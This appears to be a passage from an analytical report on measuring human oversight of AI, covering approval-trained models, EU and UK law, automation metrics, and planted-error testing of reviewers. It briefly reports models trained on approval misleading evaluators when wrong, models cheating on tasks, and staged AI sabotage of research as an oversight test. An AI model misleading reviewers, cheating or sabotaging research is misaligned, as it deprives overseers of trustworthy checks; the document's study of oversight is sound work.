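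The distinction applies to human approvals too. If the payment team's reviewers work carefully and nobody trains on their decisions, a rising approval rate may well mean that the agent has improved. But if the supplier trains the agent on those decisions, the rise could also mean that the agent's changes have become easier to approve. The team may not know whether this training is happening, because the supplier decides how to use the data.

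### Better rewards and help for evaluators

The main counterargument is that developers can improve the signal. If approval rewards persuasive mistakes because reviewers miss them, a reward that tracks correctness more closely should remove most of the incentive. Wen and colleagues tested this by also training models on whether the output was correct. Accuracy improved, and the models misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. The doubts about their code weaken this evidence, but the result is what one would expect. Such an improvement is easiest to achieve where someone already has the right answers, or tests thorough enough to stand in for them, but human oversight matters most where nobody has either.

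AI can help with some of those cases by making evaluators better at finding mistakes. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person who has not read the source text picks the winner. The questions came from the same collection Wen and colleagues used. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the text nor a debate. Training or selecting the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, presumably because each debater faced an equally persuasive opponent that could point out flaws in its argument.

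Other ways to help reviewers include AI-written criticism and AI-generated test cases. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of such help did not test it on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that training on approval would be expected to produce. If developers reward an agent for satisfying both a reviewer and an AI critic, training will favour mistakes that both miss, though there should be fewer of those.

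*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is evidence against the idea that more training inevitably brings more cheating. But the finding doesn't show which change in training caused the improvement, and a model that never cheats can still make mistakes in code that reviewers find easy to approve.

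Mitchell and colleagues accept that training on people's preferences can be part of an oversight system, provided that developers check the approvals against an independent measure of how good the oversight was. The payment team's supplier would have to find out how many errors the reviewers miss before counting their approvals as evidence of good code.

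## Legal tests and public figures for human oversight

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to score loan applications, and a clerk confirms or changes each recommendation. The software logs every decision, and at first only the head of lending reads the log, to find the system's mistakes. Then the legal department asks how the bank would prove to a regulator that people oversee the system. The main European laws on human oversight don't set a figure, so the department takes two from the log: clerks reviewed 100% of the recommendations and changed 3%. The clerks' managers now have a reason to keep both numbers at levels the lawyers find acceptable, and the log becomes less useful to the head of lending.

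Something similar can happen to an AI company that publishes the share of its work that still involves people, because reporters and lawmakers will compare next year's share with this year's.

The bank is subject to the EU's AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but their oversight rules would not normally apply to the payment team, because its coding agent makes no decisions about individuals.

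### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including most credit scoring and recruitment software. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

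Almost all of these legal requirements concern what people *can* do. A provider that has built a working override button has met the requirement for one, even if a bank's clerks never use it when they should.

These duties do not apply yet. Most of them would have started in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as credit and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed the change in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026. A summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), describes the regulation as the first formal set of amendments to the Act.

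If the bank's system is on the market before December 2027, the Act will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

One official reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, so the content of these standards will matter a good deal for oversight. A standard could require companies to produce certain documents or to test whether overseers catch errors, and companies will do whichever it requires.

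The Act is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The system's log must identify both people, but it would contain the same two names if the second person had simply agreed with the first, which the nurses in Westbrook's study could nearly always do.

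Breaches can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the systems that the EU's AI Office supervises directly, the amendment also lets the office inspect premises, order companies to keep documents and fine them for misleading information. This should discourage forged records but does less to prevent empty reviews, because a log of a clerk clicking "confirm" is accurate even if the clerk checked nothing.

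In "Automation Bias in the AI Act" (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the Act's clause on automation bias puts the duty mainly on providers, although much of the bias comes from the setting in which people use a system, such as the time a bank allows per application. They also question whether the law should require awareness rather than regulate the risk of over-reliance directly. A provider can show that its screen carries a warning, but it would be hard to prove in court whether a clerk was aware of a bias. A clerk who knows about the bias can still give in to it at the end of a long shift.

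### Article 22 and meaningful involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply, for instance where the person has consented, but the organisation must then usually let them obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not apply if a clerk takes a real part in each loan decision. This gives the bank a strong incentive to show that a clerk was involved. European data protection authorities anticipated this and warned in their 2018 guidelines that organisations cannot avoid the rule by "fabricating human involvement". Under the guidelines, oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and the person responsible must consider all the relevant data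 and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

Courts have been willing to examine whether formal human review is meaningful in practice. Uber told Dutch judges that at least two members of a specialist team had to agree before it deactivated a driver's account for suspected fraud. A lower court accepted in 2021 that these were human decisions. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed and found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. Requiring two employees to agree was therefore not enough, although better documentation of their expertise might have helped Uber.

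The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach later that year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. This test depends on what happens to applicants, which is harder to fake than a job description. But it gives the bank a reason to have its clerks sometimes depart from the score, and the earlier objections to override-rate targets apply here too.

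In the United Kingdom, a 2025 law replaced Article 22 with provisions that took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The new rules allow most such decisions, provided that people can learn about them, comment on them, contest them and obtain human intervention, but keep tighter limits on decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. A British bank therefore has less reason to pretend that a clerk decides, which may reduce empty review more than any definition of "meaningful" could.

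The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, wrote its guidance on AI and data protection under the older wording of the law. Under that guidance, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. But a clerk who agreed for good reasons may find that hard to demonstrate.

### The same file from an empty review

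The bank can assemble a thick compliance file under either law. Most of it would look the same if the clerks checked nothing:

| Evidence | Where it helps | Would it differ if clerks checked nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Override and stop buttons | Article 14 | No |
| Training certificates, including on automation bias | Articles 14 and 26 | No |
| Job descriptions that let clerks change decisions | Both laws | No |
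| Impact assessment describing the clerk's role | Article 22 | No |
| Record of accepted and changed recommendations, with reasons | Both laws | Somewhat, unless clerks add token changes and template reasons |
| Log of which documents each clerk opened | Both laws | Yes, until clerks learn to open them without reading |
| Decisions overturned on appeal | Article 22 | Yes, but slowly, and only where applicants complain |
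| Clerks' answers to cases with known errors | Both laws | Yes |

The items marked "No" still have some value. A clerk without authority or training can't oversee anything, so a missing certificate or job description is good evidence of a problem, although having these documents isn't evidence that there is no problem. The ICO has suggested the kind of check in the last row, giving reviewers deliberately misleading data to see whether they disagree with the system.

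### Green's argument

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argued in "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022) that oversight policies can do harm even when organisations follow them. Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials keep their discretion, and others required human input to be meaningful. All of them relied on people being able to catch an algorithm's mistakes, and Green's review of the research suggested that people mostly can't do this reliably.

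If human oversight doesn't work but everyone believes it does, requiring it makes a flawed algorithm easier to adopt. The agency can answer critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and the vendor can blame that official when something goes wrong. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score from a system whose maker kept its method secret, provided that the score was not determinative and came with written warnings about its limits. The court did not require evidence that judges who read the warnings would make better use of the score.

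Green's claim about human ability fits the cases from Anthropic's permission-prompt study and from Cigna. The claim about legitimacy is harder to establish, because a survey of policies can't show what agencies would have done without those policies. Some might have bought the same systems and removed the official.

One reply is that human oversight has purposes besides catching errors. In "Humans in the Loop" (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list nine roles that a person in an automated process may play, including correcting mistakes, justifying the decision, treating the affected person with dignity and being someone to hold liable. On this view, a refused applicant needs somebody to complain to, even if that person would rarely have spotted the error unprompted. Appeals are also easier to review, because the applicant can point to the mistake, such as a debt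 that belongs to someone with the same name. This reply works well for refusals but does little for people who never learn that a system passed them over.

The law can also hold the wrong person accountable. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor oversight arrangements create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. For example, a clerk with 90 seconds per application can be held accountable for an error, even though the person who set that time limit is the one who could have prevented it.

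Another reply is to define the duty by performance, so that the bank would have to show a result, whoever or whatever achieves it. Green's proposal would partly do this. Agencies would have to justify using an algorithm and give evidence that people can carry out the planned oversight, and the public would review this case before adoption. Article 14 could support a similar reading, since it requires *effective* oversight with the aim of reducing risk.

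A performance duty has its own measurement problem. In lending, a wrongly approved loan shows up in the bank's records when the borrower defaults, but if the bank wrongly refuses an applicant, it never finds out that they would have repaid. A target for the overall error rate would therefore tend to count only wrong approvals, and clerks could meet it by refusing more people. The bank might also meet a performance target by using a better model and no clerks. That would be fine if oversight exists only to catch errors, but unacceptable if applicants are owed a person who can answer for the decision.

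Some useful oversight may not involve reviewing individual decisions. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people look at results over weeks and retrain or redesign the system, and from compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. An analyst with a year of decisions can see that the system treats an entire neighbourhood unfairly, which a clerk can't see from one application. If the bank measured oversight by counting reviewed applications, it would leave out the analyst's work.

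### How to test for compliance

Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum describe the practical difficulty in "How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?" (2025). Checklists are simple but may not capture whether oversight works. Experiments can measure that, but they take a lot of resources and their results depend on the context. Results from a test of loan clerks are weak evidence about radiologists, or even about loan clerks at a bank with half the staff.

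In a hypothetical case where 30 clerks each assess 40 test applications at 15 minutes apiece, the test takes 300 hours of their time, not counting the work of preparing realistic cases. An assessor could go through a checklist in an afternoon. The bank would also have to decide when to repeat the test. Langer and colleagues raise this question of updating, which is difficult for AI systems because a new version of the model may make different mistakes from the ones the clerks learned to catch.

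Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the legal standards are hard to turn into metrics. Suppose the clerks catch 60% of the wrong recommendations. Article 14 doesn't state whether this is effective, and the answer presumably depends on how many errors there are and how much harm each one does. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards should refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers responsible. This would at least keep a list of training certificates from becoming the permanent definition of compliance. A regulator short of staff might sensibly start with checklists for everyone and reserve experiments for the systems that can do the most damage.

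### Research metrics as thresholds

AI companies increasingly use AI to do their own research, and governments want to know whether people still control it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for tracking this. They offer them for monitoring and recommend reading them together, but they also mention that policymakers may want to set minimum levels of human involvement. The rules in this table are invented, to show what could happen to the metrics closest to oversight if a regulator attached a threshold to each:

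| Metric | Possible rule | Cheap way to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys on AI's role in major decisions | AI must not play a crucial role | Staff rate its role lower |
| Researchers' time, by activity | At least 20% goes to reviewing AI output | Leave the output open on the screen |
| Defects in AI-made work, by level of review | At most 2% of reviewed items are defective | Look less hard for defects |
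| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | At most five a year | Monitor less, or call them misunderstandings |
| Staged sabotage that oversight catches | At least 90% | Stage obvious sabotage |
| Number of researchers on each team | At least 50 on safety | Change job titles |
| List of actions that need human approval | Every training run is on it | Approve without reading |

The defect metric is the most informative of these when nobody has to meet a target, because it requires companies to record what kind of review each item received and when any defect was found. A maximum allowed defect rate would reward companies for missing defects. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reviewed items are defective. A company that searches hard and finds 40 reports a rate of 4%, while one that finds 20 reports 2%, so a threshold between those rates would pass only the company that missed more. Chan and colleagues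 note that companies may also define review differently, from a quick glance to a detailed audit. With a threshold, a company that counts glances could most easily show that people had reviewed everything.

The remaining metrics cover capabilities, productivity and spending, and some of them would have odd effects if used as limits. For example, the share of research spending that goes to computing power should rise as AI replaces staff. A company that spends $800 million on computing and $200 million on everything else has a share of 80%, but it could lower that to 75% by raising salaries by $67 million, without changing who does the research.

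Chan and colleagues expect some reports to understate AI's role. Staff may play down its part in important decisions to protect their reputations, and companies may understate automation because they fear government intervention. A minimum for human involvement or a maximum for automation would add to this pressure. Investors and customers create pressure to overstate automation. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports a figure that a company might well want to publicise. The same company can therefore have reasons to exaggerate automation in one document and play it down in another. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations corroborate the figures or collect them with standard methods.

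### Google DeepMind's 88%

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's article "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet". The figure was part of an argument about the speed of Google's AI research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* concludes that AI is automating some components of that research while people remain involved, with no significant end-to-end acceleration. The 88% figure is quite useful as evidence that AI agents don't yet run the research alone, but it is misleading if a reader takes it to mean that people check 88% of the code.

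Steering normally happens before or during the work, while verification comes once there is something to examine. An engineer who types "make the data loader faster" has steered the change, and so has one who spends a morning correcting the agent's approach. It is less clear whether reading and approving a finished change counts as a contribution. In The Decoder's article, Google also states that human developers review its AI-generated code. If review alone counted as a contribution, the figure should have been close to 100%, so it probably counts something other than review, unless the two statements cover different code or the practice has changed.

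A figure of this kind can stay the same while checking declines. Suppose engineers have 200 hours a month to check 1,000 changes made by agents and people, and humans steer 880 of them, or 88%. That leaves 12 minutes per change. If output grows to 4,000 changes and humans steer 3,520, the share is still 88%, but each change gets only three minutes. The agents could also ask one multiple-choice question per change, which would push the share towards 100% and add almost no scrutiny. The figure could also fall while checking improves, if the company let agents work alone on more changes and had engineers examine the results thoroughly.

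Working practices are already changing in ways that a simple count would miss. Google Cloud describes teams in distant time zones that approve changes on condition that the tests pass, which avoids 12-hour delays. Reviewers also get an AI-written guide to each change that assesses its risk and lists what is likely to break. Both practices are sensible, and a good guide may help reviewers find the risky lines. But a reviewer may read only the guide, or somebody may alter the code after approval if the tests fail, and the record would still show a human approval.

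Google could make its figure more informative by splitting it into changes for which a person only set the task, changes in which a person redirected the agent or edited the code, and changes that a second person examined afterwards. Readers could then see, for example, if the first group grew from 20% to 60% of all changes, even if the total stayed at 88%.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) mostly describes the human role in words. People still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. OpenAI's November follow-up covers agent use, researchers' time and lines of code changed, which are closer to the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose. Nobody can inflate the verbal description as they could a percentage, but it is also hard to disprove, since it would remain true even if an AI system recommended every deployment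 and a person agreed each time.

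## Planted errors as a direct measure of detection

A reviewer who always agrees with an AI system may be checking its work carefully or not at all, and an organisation can plant errors to help find out which. It puts known mistakes into the work without warning the reviewer, then records how many the reviewer finds. The detection rate is that number divided by the number planted.

### Choosing, hiding and removing the errors

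The payment team should plant errors like those its agents make, and its own past mistakes are a good source. Invented errors need screening because some are ambiguous or impossible to spot. For *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, a junior radiologist inserted errors into 100 reports, and board-certified colleagues decided by consensus which ones to keep. They kept 397 errors and left another 20 reports error-free. The test also needs items without errors, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

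Some of the planted errors should be omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. Seven of the errors were missed by every system, and Litvak had made all seven by deleting information. Human reviewers may do better, but a team that plants only faulty lines of code won't learn whether its reviewers would notice a missing security check.

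The planted errors then go into randomly chosen changes in the ordinary queue, with nothing in their format or timing to reveal them. If nobody opens a change, the error planted in it counts against coverage, not the detection rate.

A staged test is safer but less informative. Chan and colleagues propose that AI developers instruct an AI system to sabotage research in a sealed-off copy of their working environment and report the share of attempts that their oversight catches. They rate the test's feasibility as low to moderate and note that a controlled experiment doesn't quite measure the oversight achieved in real work.

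A planted error that a reviewer misses in a live queue can do damage. BCG's *When a Human in the Loop Is Not Enough* (2025) suggests that a bank might insert an incorrect AI output to see whether a call-centre worker passes it along. If the worker does, a customer gets the wrong information unless something stops the message. The payment team could put each plant in a disposable copy of the code that its release system blocks from merging. Changing only the text on the reviewer's screen, as in Anthropic's permission-prompt study, is simpler, but a reviewer who ran the code would then run the correct version. Once the reviewer has decided, the system should reveal the plant and send the original change for review. Somebody outside the review team should keep a list of the plants and confirm that each one has been removed.

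### Thirty-four catches out of forty

Suppose the team plants 40 errors in a quarter and its reviewers catch 34, a detection rate of 85%. With so few planted errors, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 71% to 93% (using Wilson's method for proportions). That rules out the 20% detection rate of reviewers who skim, but it can't separate a good quarter from a mediocre one. Narrowing the interval to five points either way would take about 200 planted errors.

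Scores for individual reviewers are much less reliable. If eight reviewers get five planted errors each, a reviewer whose true detection rate is 85% will still miss two or more about one time in six.

The rate can also be used to estimate how many real errors the reviewers missed. If they found 17 real errors in the same quarter, there were probably about 17 / 0.85 = 20 in total, so they missed about three. Harlan Mills, a software engineer at IBM, proposed this kind of calculation in the early 1970s. The calculation assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones.

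That assumption fails if reviewers can recognise the plants. Let R be the measured rate and s the share of plants that reviewers recognise and therefore always catch. Their detection rate on the rest is

d = (R − s) / (1 − s).

| Share of plants recognised | Measured rate | Rate on the other plants |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 85% |
| 25% | 85% | 80% |
| 50% | 85% | 70% |
| 75% | 85% | 40% |
| 85% | 85% | 0% |

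If reviewers recognise half of the 40 plants as tests, they catch all 20 of those but only 14 of the other 20, a rate of 70% with an interval from about 48% to 85%. The team would normally not know which row applied to it. It could ask reviewers after each catch whether they had suspected a test, but reviewers who want to protect their scores may not admit it.

### Threat images in airport baggage

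Airports have long planted errors in routine baggage screening. Threat image projection (TIP) adds pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags. Maguire and Dunn evaluated an early version for checked baggage on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether it was planted. If so, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. Otherwise, staff search the bag.

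Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million threat image projection (TIP) events from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The system had added a threat image to 2.9% of bags. To check whether TIP scores reflected detection of real threats, they compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which testers tried to get real prohibited items through in their baggage. Screeners whose TIP score was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

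The score is therefore useful for comparing screeners, but Buser and colleagues warn that someone who scores 90% should not be expected to find 90% of real threats. In covert tests, screeners found 79% of the items, less than one would expect from their TIP scores. Buser and colleagues also cite a study in which screeners thought about a third of TIP images looked unrealistic.

Judging individual screeners took a lot of data. With roughly 100 events per screener, the scores reached a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners reflected real differences. That is enough to compare groups, but for decisions about one person, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 events in six months. In the last half-year, 82% of screeners had not seen enough images to reach that level. Yet EU rules require extra training for anyone who scores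 below a threshold, and some airports attach rewards or penalties to the score.

Scores rose over the four years until so many screeners were near the maximum that the measure barely distinguished between them. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognize the images, and Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. The airport had two libraries, each with about 250 threat items photographed from four angles, and replaced at least 10% of the images a year. An average screener saw about 690 projected threats a year, enough to see the typical item more than once.

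### The low-prevalence effect

According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, airports also use TIP to show screeners threats more often and to give them feedback that real threats almost never provide.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 by varying how often a target appeared in a search task. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets instead of 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the same effect in trained radiologists and US airport screeners.

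Part of the cause is less thorough searching. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which, when targets were rare, people looked at fewer objects and decided sooner that no target was present. They also became less willing to report a target, so they made fewer false alarms as well as fewer correct detections.

Planting errors can reverse this, but it will probably also increase false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved the detection of rare ones, and they also raised false alarms. When a code reviewer raises a false alarm, a developer has to spend time showing that the change is sound.

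How much planted errors raise the share of faulty changes depends on how good the agents are. At present 5% of the payment team's 1,000 changes contain an error, and adding 40 changes with planted errors would raise that to 8.7%. If the agents improved until only five changes in 1,000 were faulty, the same 40 would raise the share from 0.5% to 4.3%. That is a much larger relative increase, but eight of every nine errors that reviewers encountered would then be tests.

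This also means a team can't plant errors for a month, stop, and quote the result for the rest of the year. Reviewers would probably find fewer errors once the planting stopped. The size of the drop is hard to predict, because most of this research is about searching pictures, and reading code is a different task.

### Mutation testing in software

Programmers use planted errors to judge automated tests, for which coverage is also a flawed metric. Code coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during testing. A test can run a line without checking the result, so a team can meet a 100% coverage target with tests that almost never fail.

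Mutation testing, which dates from the 1970s, measures how well a program's tests detect planted errors. A tool makes a small change to the program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and runs the tests on the changed version, called a mutant. If any test fails, the tests have caught the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants caught, excluding those that behave the same as the original program.

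Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes compared the two measures in "Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness" (2014). Among test suites of the same size, code coverage had only a low to moderate correlation with the share of mutants caught. In the same year, René Just and colleagues examined whether mutants are a fair substitute for real faults. Common kinds of mutant matched 73% of the 357 real faults they studied. This is encouraging, but mutants would not represent the other 27%.

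Developers can game the mutation score as well. A test that records the program's current behavior and fails if anything changes will catch many mutants. But if the refund function already rounds the wrong way, the test will pass, and it will fail when someone fixes the rounding.

A mutation testing tool can run the same tests on thousands of mutants, which are deliberately altered versions of a program. Human reviewers get tired and remember what they've already seen, so a team can plant far fewer errors and has to keep making new ones.

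### Trials with AI-generated work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's solutions contained a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks participants had to run. Participants knew these checks covered only basic functionality. They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

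They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on the others, though they presumably spent some of the extra time fixing the defect. Skill helped, but advanced programmers still fixed only 57% of the defects.

Other solutions contained an obvious defect that made the checks fail. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after one of these, but 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. This suggests that a failure makes people alert only briefly, but the 1 of 11 figure comes from six people. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects after an obvious failure than before one.

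Reviewers did better in *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026). Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos, then saw an AI system's scores and rated how much they agreed with them. Dong and colleagues had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The reviewers knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. Their agreement ratings would rank a random altered score below a random sound one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They had already scored every video themselves, which probably made large discrepancies easier to notice.

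*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors chose the right main diagnosis 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors. If the whole gap came from the three corrupted cases, the first group was right in about 62% of those.

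Rarity can't explain failures like these, since the planted errors were common. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which errors were also common. Radiologists read 40 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product, and 12 of the suggestions were wrong. Even very experienced readers rated only 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right. Reviewers can still trust a plausible answer even if more frequent errors keep them alert.

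### Raising the score without better checking

Once the detection rate becomes a target, reviewers have a reason to learn what planted errors look like. A planted error might be tidier than the agents' usual code, or appear in a change that no customer asked for. Reviewers can pick up such clues without meaning to cheat, as some airport screeners seem to have done with artificial-looking images. Using real past errors, and using each only once, makes planted errors harder to recognize.

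Colleagues can also warn each other. Suppose four reviewers each find 70% of errors alone. The team sends the same planted error to all four in turn, and whoever finds it tells the rest. The first reviewer catches 70% of such errors and the fourth 99%, for an average of 89%. A catch rate that rises with each recipient is a good sign that reviewers are warning each other.

Managers can raise the score more easily by planting easy errors. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in one task and 8% in another, so the choice of defects largely determines the score. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of threats that are representative of what screeners have to find. Buser and colleagues add that airports should replace the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.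 A manager with a target of 90% would be reluctant to do that, so someone who gains nothing from a high score should choose the planted errors.

The most harmful way for reviewers to respond may be to search only for the planted kind of error. In an experiment in *How did I miss that?*, people looked for specific objects and for any member of a broader category. When category targets were rarer, people missed 37.5% of them but only 5% of the specific objects. Category targets were harder to find even when both kinds were equally common, but the gap was smaller, and it disappeared when category targets were four times as common. A team that mostly plants rounding errors may therefore get better at finding rounding errors and worse at finding security holes. Bonuses could strengthen or weaken this tendency. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people favour both frequent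 and well-rewarded targets, that frequency matters more, and that higher rewards for rare targets helped people find them.

Reviewers can now also use AI to find planted errors. The best system in Litvak's test found 71 of the 100 planted errors, and all the systems together found 93, though false alarms were not counted. A reviewer who pasted every change into several such tools might score well without reading any code.

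### Deception, trust and cost

Planting errors means deceiving colleagues, and it can go badly if they never agreed to it. In 2020 researchers at the University of Minnesota sent flawed changes to the volunteers who maintain the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to see whether review would catch them. The researchers said they had made sure none of the flaws entered the kernel. When the maintainers found out, they stopped accepting contributions from the university and re-examined hundreds of its earlier ones. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

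The usual response to concerns about consent is to announce the programme but not the individual plants. Screeners at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied knew that threat image projection (TIP) was monitoring them, and their TIP scores still predicted their performance in covert tests. Reviewers who know that tests exist may read more carefully, which is partly the aim. However, Buser and colleagues note that screeners who meet threats only through TIP may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no projected threat. A code reviewer who takes every odd line for a test could make a similar mistake.

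Staff may also fear that managers are setting traps for them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors in AI agents' output, and suggest giving staff who miss one a break, a different task or retraining. These responses are easier to accept than a penalty, and fairer when each person is tested on only a handful of planted errors.

Preparing planted errors takes considerable time. Dong and colleagues had to discard 8 of their 34 as invalid, and at that rate the payment team would need to prepare about 52 to end up with 40 valid ones. If each took two hours to write and check, that would be more than 100 hours a quarter, not counting the reviewers' time. BCG advises companies to include such tests in their budgets, because otherwise they will overestimate the time that AI saves.

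The hours spent on planted errors could go to a second reviewer instead. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. If the only aim is to catch more errors, adding a second reviewer may be the better use of time. But two reviewers can agree on a change and both be wrong without their records showing it, whereas the team already knows the right answer for a planted error.

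## Random re-checks, independent checkers and lower stakes on the figure

A team that can't have every change reviewed twice can still send a random few to a second reviewer. These re-checks are meant to keep the first reviewers reading the changes, since nobody knows in advance which approvals will be checked again. The re-checks themselves won't catch many errors.

### When skipping a check stops paying

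Game theorists analyse such arrangements as inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources tries to make someone meet an obligation they would rather avoid. Typical applications are arms control, tax audits and fare dodging. According to *Timely inspection and deterrence*, inspections deter violations if the inspected party expects to gain less from breaking the rules than from following them.

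Suppose a reviewer can approve a change unread and save effort worth S dollars. Somebody re-checks the change with probability p. It contains an error with probability q, and the re-check finds that error with probability r. The reviewer then suffers a penalty F, which could be a lost bonus or a damaged reputation as well as a fine. Skipping stops paying when

p × q × r × F > S.

Suppose reading a change properly takes 20 dollars' worth of effort, the payment team re-checks 5% of its changes, 5% of changes contain an error, and a re-check finds 90% of errors. Only about one skipped review in 444 then leads to a penalty, so to deter skipping, the penalty has to exceed 20 / 0.00225, or about 8,900 dollars. If better agents cut the error rate to 0.5%, it has to exceed about 89,000 dollars.

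Even these figures are too low, because the condition assumes that careful reviewers find every error. If they find 70%, they still incur penalties for the other 30%, so skipping the review raises their expected penalties by less. The penalty then has to be about 12,700 dollars, and careful reviewers lose an average of 8.60 dollars per change for honest mistakes.

Re-checks deter much better if they don't depend on finding a rare error. Soon after an approval, and without warning, a re-checker can ask the reviewer what the change does and how it could fail. Planted errors also help, because the team knows where they are. The table goes back to the simpler assumption that careful reviewers find everything:

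| What the team does | Chance that a skipped review comes to light | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| Searches 5% of changes for errors | 0.2% | $8,900 |
| Searches 25% of changes for errors | 1.1% | $1,800 |
| Searches every change for errors | 4.5% | $440 |
| Questions reviewers about 5% of changes and spots 80% of those who skipped | 4% | $500 |
| Plants an error in 4% of changes | 4% | $500 |

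Questioning reviewers about one change in 20 therefore deters nearly as well as searching all of them again. At ten minutes each, 50 conversations would take each side about eight hours a quarter. The 80% is a guess, though. A reviewer could ask an AI system for a summary of the change just before answering, and a careful reviewer could forget the details within days.

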